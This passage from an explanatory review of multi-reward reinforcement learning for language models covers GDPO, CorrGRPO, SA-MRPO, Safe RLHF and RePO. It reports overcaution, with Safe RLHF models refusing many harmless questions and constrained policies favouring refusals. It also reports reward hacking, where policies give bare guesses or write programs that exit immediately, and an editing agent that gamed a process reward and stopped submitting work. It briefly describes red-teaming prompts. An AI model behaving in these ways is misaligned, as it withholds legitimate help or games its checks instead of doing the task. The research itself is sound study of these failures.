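The mathematics training used one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of responses over the limit.

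| Model | Before this training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for every model. Both methods left all three models less accurate on AIME than before, but GDPO shortened the answers with a smaller loss of accuracy. On four other mathematics tests the two methods were closer, and GRPO was slightly more accurate in several cases.

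In the training curves, both methods reached a nearly full length reward within about 100 steps, and correctness fell as they did so, which may explain why accuracy suffered. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. Changing the reward so that only correct responses could earn the length reward did work. With this condition, GDPO raised the same model's AIME accuracy to 57.7%, above its starting point, with 12.3% of responses over the limit. GRPO with the same condition reached 53.3% accuracy, with 29.2% of responses over the limit.

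In a third test, on programming, Liu and colleagues added a reward for code that runs without errors. With three rewards, GDPO and GRPO passed about the same share of test cases, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its responses were less often too long.

Standardising has its own weakness when most of a group ties. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to talk with simulated dementia patients, and in any one turn most rollouts left the patient's distress unchanged. If seven of eight rollouts score 0 and one scores 1, standardising gives the successful rollout +2.47 and each of the others −0.35. Song and colleagues instead replace each score with its rank, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with tied rollouts sharing a rank. In this example, the successful rollout gets +1 and the tied ones still get −0.14 each, in the same proportion as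 before, although Song and colleagues say that ranking avoids penalising tied rollouts. Ranking does limit how far a single unusual score can pull the update.

### Correlated rewards and mastered rewards

Two later methods start from different complaints about normalisation. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, look at the denominator of the GRPO formula. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts, so a reward with a large numerical range can dominate it. In their example with three rewards, the variance of one reward makes up 91% of the total, and the close relationship between the other two hardly registers. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with a correlation, which does not depend on scale:

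A_j = ( R_j − mean(R) ) / √( Σ_k Σ_m ρ_km )

Here ρ_km is the correlation between rewards k and m within the group, and a reward that doesn't vary contributes zero.

In the two-rollout example, CorrGRPO gives advantages of ±0.5 whether the better rollout earns one reward or both, because the second reward rises and falls exactly with the first. GDPO doubles the advantage when the better rollout earns both. Which treatment is better depends on what the rewards measure. If one reward checks that a program compiles and another checks that it runs, GDPO may be counting a single success twice. But a response that is both correct and short has succeeded at two different things, so the larger advantage makes more sense in that case.

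CorrGRPO only partly removes double counting. Hu and colleagues show that it multiplies all the GRPO advantages in a group by the same positive number. This changes how much each prompt counts, but the long correct answer and the short wrong one still tie, and two copies of one reward still outweigh a third reward. They describe another method from 2026, reward-decorrelated policy optimization, that removes shared variation from the rewards before adding them.

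The main experiment compared CorrGRPO with GDPO and GRPO by training Qwen2.5-Coder models on programming problems with seven rewards, ranging from correct formatting to passing every test. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average success rate on four benchmarks was 51.49% with CorrGRPO, 48.88% with GDPO and 47.28% with GRPO. CorrGRPO also had the highest average at the three smaller sizes. In a separate experiment, which did not include GDPO, agents had to complete a user's task while resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. On a benchmark not used in training, CorrGRPO raised a combined score for usefulness and security from 31.38% to 47.88% for one 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 57.38% to 58.63% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

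Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, object that an objective the policy has nearly mastered keeps its full influence. If three of four rollouts are short enough, GDPO's first step gives the long one −1.5 for length, even if 95% of responses in the whole batch meet the limit. Their method, SA-MRPO, replaces the fixed weight w_k in GDPO's second step with

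w_k (1 − s_k)^γ

where s_k is the average reward in the batch as a fraction of its possible range. With γ = 0.75, a length reward that 95% of responses earn gets a multiplier of 0.11, while a correctness reward that 40% earn gets 0.68. Length then has about a sixth of the influence of correctness. If the policy begins to neglect length, s falls and the weight recovers.

The most informative comparison used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with rewards for correctness and brevity. It averaged accuracy over four mathematics tests and, for the trained models, over two or three training runs.

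| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW (weights depend on how much rewards vary) | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

SA-MRPO is more accurate than GDPO but writes longer answers, so part of the difference comes from trading brevity for accuracy. The fairest comparison is with SAW, whose answers are the same length. SA-MRPO leads SAW by 2.5 points, which is not much larger than the variation between training runs (about 2 points for each method). In programming, SA-MRPO passed more test cases than GDPO on three of four benchmarks but did worse on both measures on the fourth.

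The method also assumes that a reward with a low average can still be improved. If a reward is noisy or impossible to achieve, its average stays low and it keeps a high weight throughout training. Wang and colleagues found that corrupted rewards affected the method.

The people who proposed the winning method ran each of these comparisons. The later papers provide some outside evidence on GDPO, since each used it as a baseline. In the table above, GDPO scored more than 9 points higher than GRPO, with shorter answers. In Hu and colleagues' programming tests, GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other at three of the four model sizes. Normalising each reward separately seems to help a lot on some tasks and very little on others. None of the trials used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, so it is still unclear how much the result carries over to ordinary RLHF.

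### How a sum of sound rewards can be hacked

Reward hacking usually begins with a flawed measure, such as a reward model that gives answers higher scores for containing lists, whether or not the lists are helpful. Li and colleagues argue that adding rewards can cause the same kind of failure, which they call multi-reward hacking, even if every reward measures exactly what it should. A combined reward is hackable in this sense if every policy that maximises it serves the developer's true goal less well than some policy with a lower combined score.

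Suppose a model can answer a mathematics problem in two ways. A quick guess is always short and is correct 10% of the time. Careful working is correct 91% of the time and short 10%. If correctness and shortness each earn 1 point, the guess averages 1.10 points and the careful working 1.01, so training on the sum favours guessing. But if the developer values correctness nine times as much as shortness, the weights should be 0.9 and 0.1, and the guess then averages 0.19 and the careful working 0.83.

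Li and colleagues prove that in a model of this kind, GRPO produces a policy that always guesses, even if the policy starts with a strong preference for working carefully. The proof covers any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit when only one is earned. It assumes that the secondary reward is easier to earn, that there are only three possible actions, and that training follows average updates instead of random samples.

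Giving correctness nine times the weight of shortness would make careful working the better choice in the example, but GRPO can cancel this weighting when no response is correct. If none of four rollouts on a hard problem is correct and only one is short, a weight of 0.1 on shortness gives totals of 0, 0, 0 and 0.1, and the short response gets an advantage of 1.5. It would get the same advantage with a weight of 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. The low weight therefore doesn't reduce the incentive for short responses on such problems, which are where the policy most needs to learn to reason.

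The experiments used Qwen3 models trained on mathematics problems with an additional reward for answers under 200 tokens. The table gives the share of problems on which at least one of four answers was correct, followed by the average answer length in tokens.

| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 14.0% / 479 | 7.6% / 497 |
| Correctness only | 48.1% / 328 | 63.4% / 310 |
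| Equal sum | 13.8% / 9 | 22.0% / 9 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 shortness | 20.2% / 40 | 21.3% / 9 |
| MO-GRPO | 15.1% / 9 | 21.7% / 9 |
| Li and colleagues' defence (TAG) | 45.3% / 220 | 58.1% / 175 |

The policies trained on the summed rewards replied with a bare answer of about nine tokens. Normalising each reward separately did not prevent this. In programming, a reward for fast code produced programs that ran quickly but failed the tests. When the time limit was too tight for any correct program to meet, the policies learned to write programs that exited immediately.

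These failures are much worse than those in the GDPO experiments, which also combined correctness with length, probably because the length limits differ. A model can reason within GDPO's limit of 4,000 tokens, but the 200-token limit here leaves little room for reasoning, and a model can always meet it by guessing. Li and colleagues also chose their secondary rewards to provoke the failure, so their results show that it can happen but are little evidence of how often it happens in practice.

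### What the defences need

The defence, trust-anchored gating (TAG), chooses one reward as the anchor and gives no credit for the others unless a response earns the anchor. With correctness as the anchor and the default setting, a short wrong answer earns 0, a long correct one earns 0.5 and a short correct one earns 1. These are half the totals that Liu and colleagues' conditional length reward gives. Scaling every reward by the same factor doesn't change GRPO training, so the two rules produce the same training when there are two pass-or-fail rewards. TAG's new part is its method for choosing the anchor.

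To choose the anchor, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and measure how far its responses move from the original model's. They choose the reward that moves the model least, on the theory that a shortcut usually looks very different from the model's normal behaviour. In their tests, the copies trained on secondary rewards moved between 2.8 and 23 times as far as those trained on correctness, and the procedure chose correctness every time.

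TAG therefore needs a short extra training run for each reward, and at least one reward without an easy shortcut. A reward that changes the model only a little could still be the wrong one to trust. The more serious limitation for RLHF is that TAG assumes a single main objective. Helpfulness and harmlessness don't fit this assumption well, because a developer is unlikely to consider either optional.

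*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) proposes a different protection, aimed at over-optimisation, in which a reward model's score keeps rising after the quality of the responses has begun to fall. The method estimates the score at which each reward model stops being a reliable guide, then adjusts the weights during training to keep the policy from going past it. The weights act as Lagrange multipliers, which Safe RLHF also uses to enforce its safety limit. Like saturation-aware reweighting, this reduces the pressure to raise a score that is already high. But the point where a score becomes unreliable may be well below its maximum, and finding it requires a better measure of quality than the reward model.

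A threshold guards against a reward model that becomes misleading at high scores, while gating keeps an easy reward from displacing a hard one. Li and colleagues adapted the constrained method to GRPO and found that it collapsed like the plain sum. The smaller model solved 14.0% of problems and the larger model 22.2%. Because they tested an adaptation on pass-or-fail rewards, the result doesn't show that the original method fails at the problem it was designed for.

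### An editing agent that stopped finishing its work

A fixed weight that works early in training can also stop working later. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers with media tools. They used an outcome reward for the finished work. Because a task could take dozens of steps, they added a process reward based on Gemini 3.8 Flash's judgement of each step. They normalised the two rewards separately and gave the process reward a weight of 0.5.

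At first the process reward encouraged useful habits, such as looking at the footage before cutting it. After about 30 of the 50 updates, the process reward kept rising but the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools and gathering evidence until it ran out of budget, often without submitting anything. Fine Cut, in the table below, is the longest of the four kinds of task and covers sound and transitions.

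| Training | Rollouts cut off by the budget | Tool calls per rollout | Fine Cut score | Score on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 61.4 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.3% | 52.2 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Process reward, fixed weight | 44.1% | 165.8 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Process reward, weight reduced to zero | 6.2% | 99.5 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

In the last version, Zhao and colleagues kept the weight at 0.5 for 20 updates, reduced it to zero over the next 10, and then trained on the outcome reward alone. The agent still looked at far more footage than one trained only on outcomes, but it usually finished the task. Nearly all of its advantage over outcome-only training came from Fine Cut. On the three shorter kinds of task, the two agents' average scores were almost the same, at 0.568 and 0.559.

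Even the fixed weight improved Fine Cut, so the process reward contained useful information about long tasks, but it is hard to know when to withdraw it. Zhao and colleagues chose the interval after seeing where the fixed-weight run began to fail, and a developer with a different task would probably also have to watch a run fail before choosing a schedule.

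## How does Safe RLHF turn harmlessness into a constraint?

Safe RLHF adjusts the weight on harmlessness automatically, whereas Zhao and colleagues had to watch a training run fail before they knew when to reduce a weight. The weight rises while the policy's recent responses are too harmful on average and falls once they are safe enough. This requires a harm score whose zero marks the border between safe and unsafe, so Dai and colleagues at Peking University changed the annotation and the scoring model as well as the reinforcement learning.

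### What the annotators record

Annotators first check each response, together with its prompt, against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, financial crime, privacy violation and self-harm. They label it safe only if it poses no risk in any category. They then rank two responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Helpfulness covers clarity, relevance and quality, regardless of harm. In the burglar-alarm example, annotators would also label the instructions unsafe and the refusal safe.

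A ranking alone could not supply this information. In the first round of data, which had about 31,000 pairs, both responses were unsafe in 44% of pairs, both were safe in 41%, and only 15% had one safe and one unsafe response.

People find it hard to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so Dai and colleagues wrote one guide to the harm categories and another to the rankings. Their contractor tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time. The researchers then checked at least a tenth of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of the sampled labels.

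The crowdworkers agreed with one another more often on these separate questions than on a single combined ranking. They agreed about 69% of the time on helpfulness, 66.5% on safety and 61.5% on the combined ranking, compared with the 50% expected from random choices between two responses. The researchers' agreement with the crowdworkers also fell below 80% when the crowdworkers gave only a combined ranking. Even with separate questions, people still disagree about harm often enough to make the training data noisy.

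### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings in the ordinary way. If y_w is the more helpful response and y_l the less helpful one, training minimises the average of

−log σ( R(y_w, x) − R(y_l, x) )

The cost model C learns from the harmlessness data and gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Let y_h be the more harmful response in a pair and y_l the less harmful one. Let s be +1 for a response with an unsafe label and −1 for a response with a safe label. The loss for the pair is

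−log σ( C(y_h, x) − C(y_l, x) ) − log σ( s_h C(y_h, x) ) − log σ( s_l C(y_l, x) )

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry comparison. The other two terms push the cost of an unsafe response above zero and the cost of a safe response below zero.

Dai and colleagues justify the extra terms by imagining a response y₀ to the same prompt that lies on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of 0. Labelling a response y unsafe ranks it as more harmful than y₀. The Bradley-Terry formula gives this ranking a probability of σ(C(y, x) − 0) = σ(C(y, x)). Labelling y safe ranks y₀ as more harmful, which has probability σ(−C(y, x)). Each safety label therefore acts as an additional comparison with y₀, which doesn't have to be written.

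Suppose the cost model scores an unsafe response 1 and a safe response 0.5. The order is right, and the ranking term adds 0.47 to the loss. But the safe response should score below zero, and the two label terms add 0.31 and 0.97, bringing the total loss to 1.76. Lowering both scores by 0.75 leaves the ranking term unchanged and reduces the total to 1.63. The same shift would not change an ordinary reward model's loss.

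The labels also set the boundary between safe and unsafe responses at the same score for every prompt. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so an ordinary preference model could add 5 to all its scores for one prompt and subtract 5 for another without contradicting any comparison. Safe RLHF relies on an average over many prompts, which would mean very little if scores could shift this way.

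To test the value of the safety labels, Dai and colleagues trained a harm model on the first-round rankings alone. It predicted the rankings correctly 69.5% of the time but matched the safety labels only 55.4% of the time. Its scores for safe and unsafe responses overlapped so much that the researchers could find no usable threshold. The first-round cost model, trained on both rankings and labels, was better at predicting each.

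| Accuracy on test data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ranking | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Cost model, ranking | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Cost model, safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

The unified models learned from a balanced mixture of data from all three rounds, and the team used them for evaluation instead of training.

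Accuracy on the safety labels fell by about ten points after the first round. The remaining harmful responses may have been harder to recognise, because the policy that produced them had already had safety training and some of the prompts were designed to trick it. The third-round accuracy is also less impressive than it looks if the test data resembled the rest of that round, where only about 11.5% of the responses in the pairs were unsafe. A model that called every response safe would then have scored about 88.5%.

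### From every response to the average response

Ideally, the policy would be as helpful as possible while every response to every prompt had a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning works from samples and cannot easily enforce a rule about every possible response, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

maximise J_R = E[ R(y, x) ] subject to J_C = E[ C(y, x) ] + d ≤ 0

The number d is a safety margin. With d = 0, the average cost may be at most 0, and with d = 3, it may be at most −3. The team set d to 0 in the first round and 3 in the other two.

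Other accounts write the same problem differently. *Constrained Value-Aligned LLM via Safe RLHF*, PKU-Alignment's project page, writes the constraint as E[C] ≤ C_limit, so C_limit equals −d. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses d for the upper limit itself, so a larger d in that paper means a looser limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) includes the KL penalty in the objective, while Dai and colleagues add it later, in the training algorithm.

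Safe RLHF limits the average harmfulness of responses, so a model can meet the limit and still give a few very harmful ones if most are safe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee of meeting even this limit.

### The multiplier as a price on harm

A standard way to solve a problem with a limit is to charge for breaking it. The charge is the Lagrange multiplier λ, and the problem becomes

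min over policies, max over λ ≥ 0, of [ −J_R + λ J_C ]

This works as if an opponent saw the policy and then chose λ to make the total as large as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, J_C is positive, and the opponent can raise the total indefinitely by increasing λ. If the policy meets the limit, J_C is zero or negative, so λJ_C can be at most zero. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the most helpful one that meets the limit.

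For any fixed λ, the policy trains on R − λC, a weighted sum with −C as the harmlessness reward. Dai and colleagues divide the training signal by 1 + λ, which gives helpfulness a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and harmlessness a weight of λ/(1 + λ). These weights add up to 1 and form a preference vector. For example, a λ of 1 gives equal weights, while a λ of 4 gives 0.2 to helpfulness and 0.8 to harmlessness. The division also stops a large λ from inflating every update.

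PPO estimates one advantage for the reward, A_R, and another for the cost, A_C. Apart from PPO's clipping, the policy update uses

( A_R − λ A_C ) / ( 1 + λ )

A positive cost advantage means a response was more harmful than expected, so the minus sign makes responses like it less likely. Each update also includes some supervised training, for which the InstructGPT recipe uses pretraining text. Dai and colleagues had no access to their model's pretraining data, so they used its instruction data instead. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) objects that training a cost model in addition to a reward model and a policy takes a lot of memory and computation.

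*Safe RLHF* applies the KL penalty to both the reward and the cost. The reward for each token loses β times the log ratio between the policy and the reference model, and the cost gains the same amount. When PPO combines the two and divides by 1 + λ, the penalty's total coefficient is β for any λ. The October 2023 preprint uses β/2 in each term instead, which gives a total coefficient of β/2. Both versions of the paper give β as 0.1 and report the same results, so one of the two formulas presumably doesn't match what the team ran.

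The earlier example of a risky prompt with three possible responses shows how the limit affects the policy. The cost here is the harmlessness score with its sign reversed, so the full answer has a cost of 2, the safe partial answer −1 and the refusal −2. With β = 1, each limit has one value of λ at which the best policy just meets that limit.

| Limit on average cost | λ | Full answer | Safe partial answer | Refusal | Average helpfulness |
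|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 1.77 |
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 1.08 |
| −1 | 2.53 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

With a limit of 0, the policy still gives the dangerous answer more than a third of the time, because the negative costs of the other two responses offset its positive cost. Tightening the limit to −1 reduces this to 13%, with refusals replacing nearly all of the lost dangerous answers. The margin d therefore strongly affects how the policy responds, but developers have little besides the cost model's own scale to help them choose it.

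### How the multiplier moves

Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so the training algorithm updates the policy and λ in turn. The rule for λ is

ln λ_new = ln λ + α λ J_C

Here α is the step size. The algorithm estimates J_C as a moving average of the cost model's recent scores plus the margin d.

With λ = 1 and α = 0.04, the value of α in the second and third rounds, an average cost 2 above the limit gives J_C = +2. The logarithm of λ rises from 0 to 0.08, so λ rises to about 1.08 and the weight on harmlessness rises from 0.50 to 0.52. If the average cost is 2 below the limit, J_C is −2, λ falls to about 0.92, and the weight falls to 0.48.

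Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive. The right-hand side has an extra λ because the rule performs gradient ascent on λJ_C with respect to ln λ, and that gradient is λJ_C. This makes λ change faster when it is larger. With J_C at +2, one step multiplies a λ of 4 by 1.38 but a λ of 0.1 by only 1.008.

The multiplier λ responds slowly when it is small, although Dai and colleagues write that it rapidly reflects any change in the policy's harmfulness. If λ fell to 0.1 during a long safe period and J_C then jumped to +2 and stayed there, λ would need more than 110 updates to return to 1. With the first round's α of 0.01, it would need about 450, and the published training curve for that round covers only about 300 steps. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* proposes a fixed penalty instead of a changing multiplier.

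### Three rounds of training

The experiment started from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B trained on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. Dai and colleagues chose it partly because it gave both harmful and harmless responses to the same prompt, which made comparisons informative. In each round they gathered prompts, had the latest model write three to six responses to each, and sent the responses to the annotators. They then trained a new reward model and a new cost model and ran the constrained reinforcement learning. Three rounds produced the policies Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Each round used the previous round's policy as its reference model, so the KL penalty limited drift within a round but not across all three.

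The first round used about 5,300 prompts. Roughly two thirds were safety-related prompts that the model did not yet handle safely. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers also red-teamed the model, trying to provoke harmful responses. They added 464 of these red-teaming prompts in the second round and 636 in the third. Some asked the model to play a role or to list the advantages of something harmful. Others hid the request inside a different task. For instance, Beaver-v1 wrote a Python program that used race to decide whether someone would make a good government official. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, it declined to answer but then discussed knives and guns.

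On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. In one example on PKU-Alignment's project page, a user who has stolen a necklace asks how to avoid the police. Alpaca recommends destroying the evidence and changing one's appearance, while Beaver tells the user to confess.

The team also had people and GPT-4 compare the models in pairs and converted the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. The table shows Beaver-v3's Elo gain over Alpaca. The win rates in brackets follow from the usual Elo formula, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

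| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | +363.86 (89%) | +237.98 (80%) |
| GPT-4 | +244.91 (80%) | +268.31 (82%) |

The order of the improvements fits how the multiplier should work. In the first two rounds, the policy mainly became safer. By the third, it was safe enough for training to focus on helpfulness, and the unified reward model's scores rose while most responses still had a cost below zero, which counts as safe.

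These are large gains, but the test prompts were similar to the training prompts. The team combined prompts written for the same 14 harm categories, unused prompts from public datasets, and a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. Unfamiliar kinds of attack might succeed more than 2.45% of the time. Every prompt was also a single turn, so the test did not measure how the model responds when a user works towards a harmful request over a long conversation. Because the test focused on safety, the higher helpfulness score is weak evidence that the model is more helpful on everyday requests.

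### How much of the gain comes from the multiplier?

The multiplier may not account for all of the fall in harmful responses, because each round also brought new prompts, responses from a safer policy, and new reward and cost models. The safety margin also changed after the first round. To isolate the multiplier's effect, Dai and colleagues would have needed to repeat all three rounds with a fixed weight.

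The Safe RLHF paper does include a narrower comparison, using policies trained on the reward R − νC with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with Alpaca's. Weights of 5 and above improved harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 and below did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the improvements were still smaller than Safe RLHF's.

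In theory, this gap should not exist. The set of achievable average scores is convex, so the best policy under a limit is also the best policy for some fixed weight. Adjusting the multiplier can therefore help find a good weight, but it doesn't make any new policies reachable. In the three-response example, fixing λ at 0.74 from the start leads to the same policy as setting a limit of 0.

Several things could explain the result. The best fixed weight may lie between the values the team tried. A changing weight may also help during training by penalizing harm heavily at first and easing off before the policy starts refusing too much. The KL penalty may also have contributed, because the formula for the fixed-weight reward doesn't divide by 1 + ν. If those runs also used a β of 0.1, omitting the division made the penalty a third as strong relative to the rewards at ν = 2 and about a hundredth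 as strong at ν = 100, which would have given those policies more freedom to exploit errors in the reward and cost models.

The comparison is better evidence that Safe RLHF is convenient. Safe RLHF reached a good balance between helpfulness and harmlessness in one run, while the fixed-weight approach did not match it in seven. However, only GPT-4 judged the responses behind these win rates, and its estimate of Beaver-v3's helpfulness gain had differed from the crowdworkers' by more than 100 Elo points.

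With the constraint, the researchers still had to watch for reward hacking. For every method, they compared checkpoints from different points in training and used the unified models and a small human evaluation to pick one that had trained enough without over-optimising its scores.

Another test replaced the cost model with a plain safety classifier and used the classifier's raw score as the cost. Harmlessness improved much less, probably because the classifier's training data labels responses as safe or unsafe but doesn't show which of two unsafe responses is worse. That information matters most early in training, when a policy may produce several unsafe responses to the same prompt and has to be steered toward the mildest. Rankings without safety labels show which response is less harmful, but they don't set a zero point between safe and unsafe responses. The multiplier can't be adjusted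 without that point, so the method goes back to using a fixed weight. The classifier test therefore supports the design of the cost model, but it doesn't show how much adjusting the weight during training contributes.

### Later tests on other models

All of these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model that predates Llama 2, which was already out when the paper appeared. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues tested Safe RLHF on three newer models in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025). Another baseline was Reward Soup, which trains a separate policy on each reward and then averages their parameters, with no safety limit. Their own method trains a pair of models for and against each of helpfulness and harmlessness, then adds the parameter difference within each pair to a base model. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings for helpfulness, then harmlessness,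 and higher is better for both.

| Starting model | Safe RLHF | Reward Soup | Preference vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.36 / 7.48 | 5.55 / 8.65 | 5.64 / 7.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.94 / 8.44 | 5.81 / 8.60 | 6.09 / 8.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.40 / 8.47 | 4.90 / 8.70 | 4.97 / 7.36 |

Reward Soup beat Safe RLHF on both measures for two of the three models, so a good balance does not require a limit with a moving multiplier. Safe RLHF was also overcautious. Its 8-billion-parameter model refused 21.2% of a set of harmless factual questions, compared with 18.9% for Reward Soup, 10.1% for preference vectors and 6.5% for BFPO, a method based on DPO. Liang and colleagues suspect that the two reinforcement learning methods, Safe RLHF and Reward Soup, had over-optimised harmlessness. In a small human evaluation, Safe RLHF did fairly well on harmlessness, with a win rate of 0.550, but came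 last of four methods on helpfulness, with 0.318.

Liang and colleagues tested Safe RLHF as a rival to their own method and report one result for each model, so a different limit might have worked better. The GAPO experiments, which also started from Mistral-7B, suggest that the settings matter a lot. In those experiments, Safe RLHF made the model more helpful but hardly any safer than supervised fine-tuning had, whereas Liang and colleagues' Mistral model became overcautious. Safe RLHF saves a developer from choosing a weight, but the result still depends on the limit and on λ's starting value and step size.

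Other researchers have extended the annotation scheme and reused the scoring models. *Safe RLHF-V* uses separate helpfulness and safety labels for models that handle images as well as text, and grades harm as minor, moderate or severe instead of only marking whether it is present. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the released unified reward and cost models to train Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model. Liang and colleagues used the same two models as judges, alongside GPT-4o.

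The unified cost model's errors therefore affect more than the original experiment. The model misclassifies about one in seven responses on balanced test data, far more than the 2.45% of Beaver-v3's responses that crowdworkers found harmful. It can probably tell a safe policy from a dangerous one, but it is too inaccurate to show whether a policy as safe as Beaver-v3 has improved further.

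## What does the safety constraint guarantee?

A limit on average cost still allows unsafe responses. Suppose the cost model scores a policy's two responses −8 and +2. Their average is −3, which meets the limit that Dai and colleagues used in their second and third rounds, but the response scored +2 is unsafe. Costs of −12 and +6 also average −3, so the policy can make its unsafe response worse as long as it makes its safe response more cautious.

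Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this safety compensation. To see whether it happens in training, they started from a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average cost made the model no safer, because the model already met the limit. When they penalised each unsafe response instead, the number of unsafe responses fell.

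### Why the limit applies to an average

Peng and colleagues explain why Dai and colleagues' ideal, a cost of zero or less for every response, is hard to enforce. One known approach moves the policy after each update to the nearest policy that satisfies this constraint, but this would require searching an enormous space of possible texts with a cost function that has no simple formula. A language model also gives almost every text some probability, so sampling cannot prove that it will never produce an unsafe one.

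The theory behind the Lagrange multiplier is another reason to limit average cost rather than ban unsafe responses. It relies on Slater's condition, which requires some policy to fall strictly below the limit. Such a policy usually exists when the limit is on average cost. A ban amounts to requiring that the average of max(C, 0) be zero. Since this average is never negative, no policy can fall below the limit, so Slater's condition fails and the usual guarantee does not apply.

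### Charging for each unsafe response

Peng and colleagues' method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), keeps the stricter rule and replaces the multiplier with a penalty on each violation:

maximise E[ R(y, x) − λ max(C(y, x), 0) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Responses with costs of −8 and +2 have violations of 0 and 2, so the average violation is 1 and the safe response cannot offset the unsafe one. After each batch, λ rises by a step size times the average violation. It never falls, and the algorithm caps it at a maximum.

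This changes which safe answers the policy prefers. In the earlier example of a risky prompt, the full answer, the safe partial answer and the refusal have helpfulness scores of 2, 1 and −1 and costs of 2, −1 and −2. With λ = 4, Safe RLHF's combined score R − λC is −6 for the full answer, 5 for the partial answer and 7 for the refusal. RePO's scores are −6, 1 and −1. Safe RLHF prefers the refusal because it rewards lowering the cost even when a response is already safe. RePO gives no credit for costs below zero, so it prefers the partial answer, which is more helpful.

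In practice, the algorithm splits each batch by the sign of the cost. It trains on safe responses using only their helpfulness advantage, and on unsafe ones using Safe RLHF's combination of the helpfulness and cost advantages. Peng and colleagues could not cut off the cost advantage at zero, because it measures whether a response was more harmful than expected, not whether it was unsafe.

Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-3B were trained with Safe RLHF's released reward and cost models. The table gives the change in average reward from the starting model, the average cost, and two measures of the share of safe responses.

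| Model and method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
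| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca has an average cost far below zero, yet the cost model scores more than 9% of its responses as unsafe. RePO more than halves that share, with no loss of helpfulness. Peng and colleagues treat this comparison as a test of the rectified penalty alone, but RePO also never lowers λ. Other differences in training may have contributed too, because their Alpaca baseline is a model that the Safe RLHF team had already released.

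RePO does not achieve the strict ban on unsafe responses that motivates it. The proof that its objective is equivalent to this ban lets λ grow without limit, but the algorithm caps λ. GPT-4 also labeled far more responses unsafe than the cost model did, though mostly on different prompts.

### Testing the limit on held-out prompts

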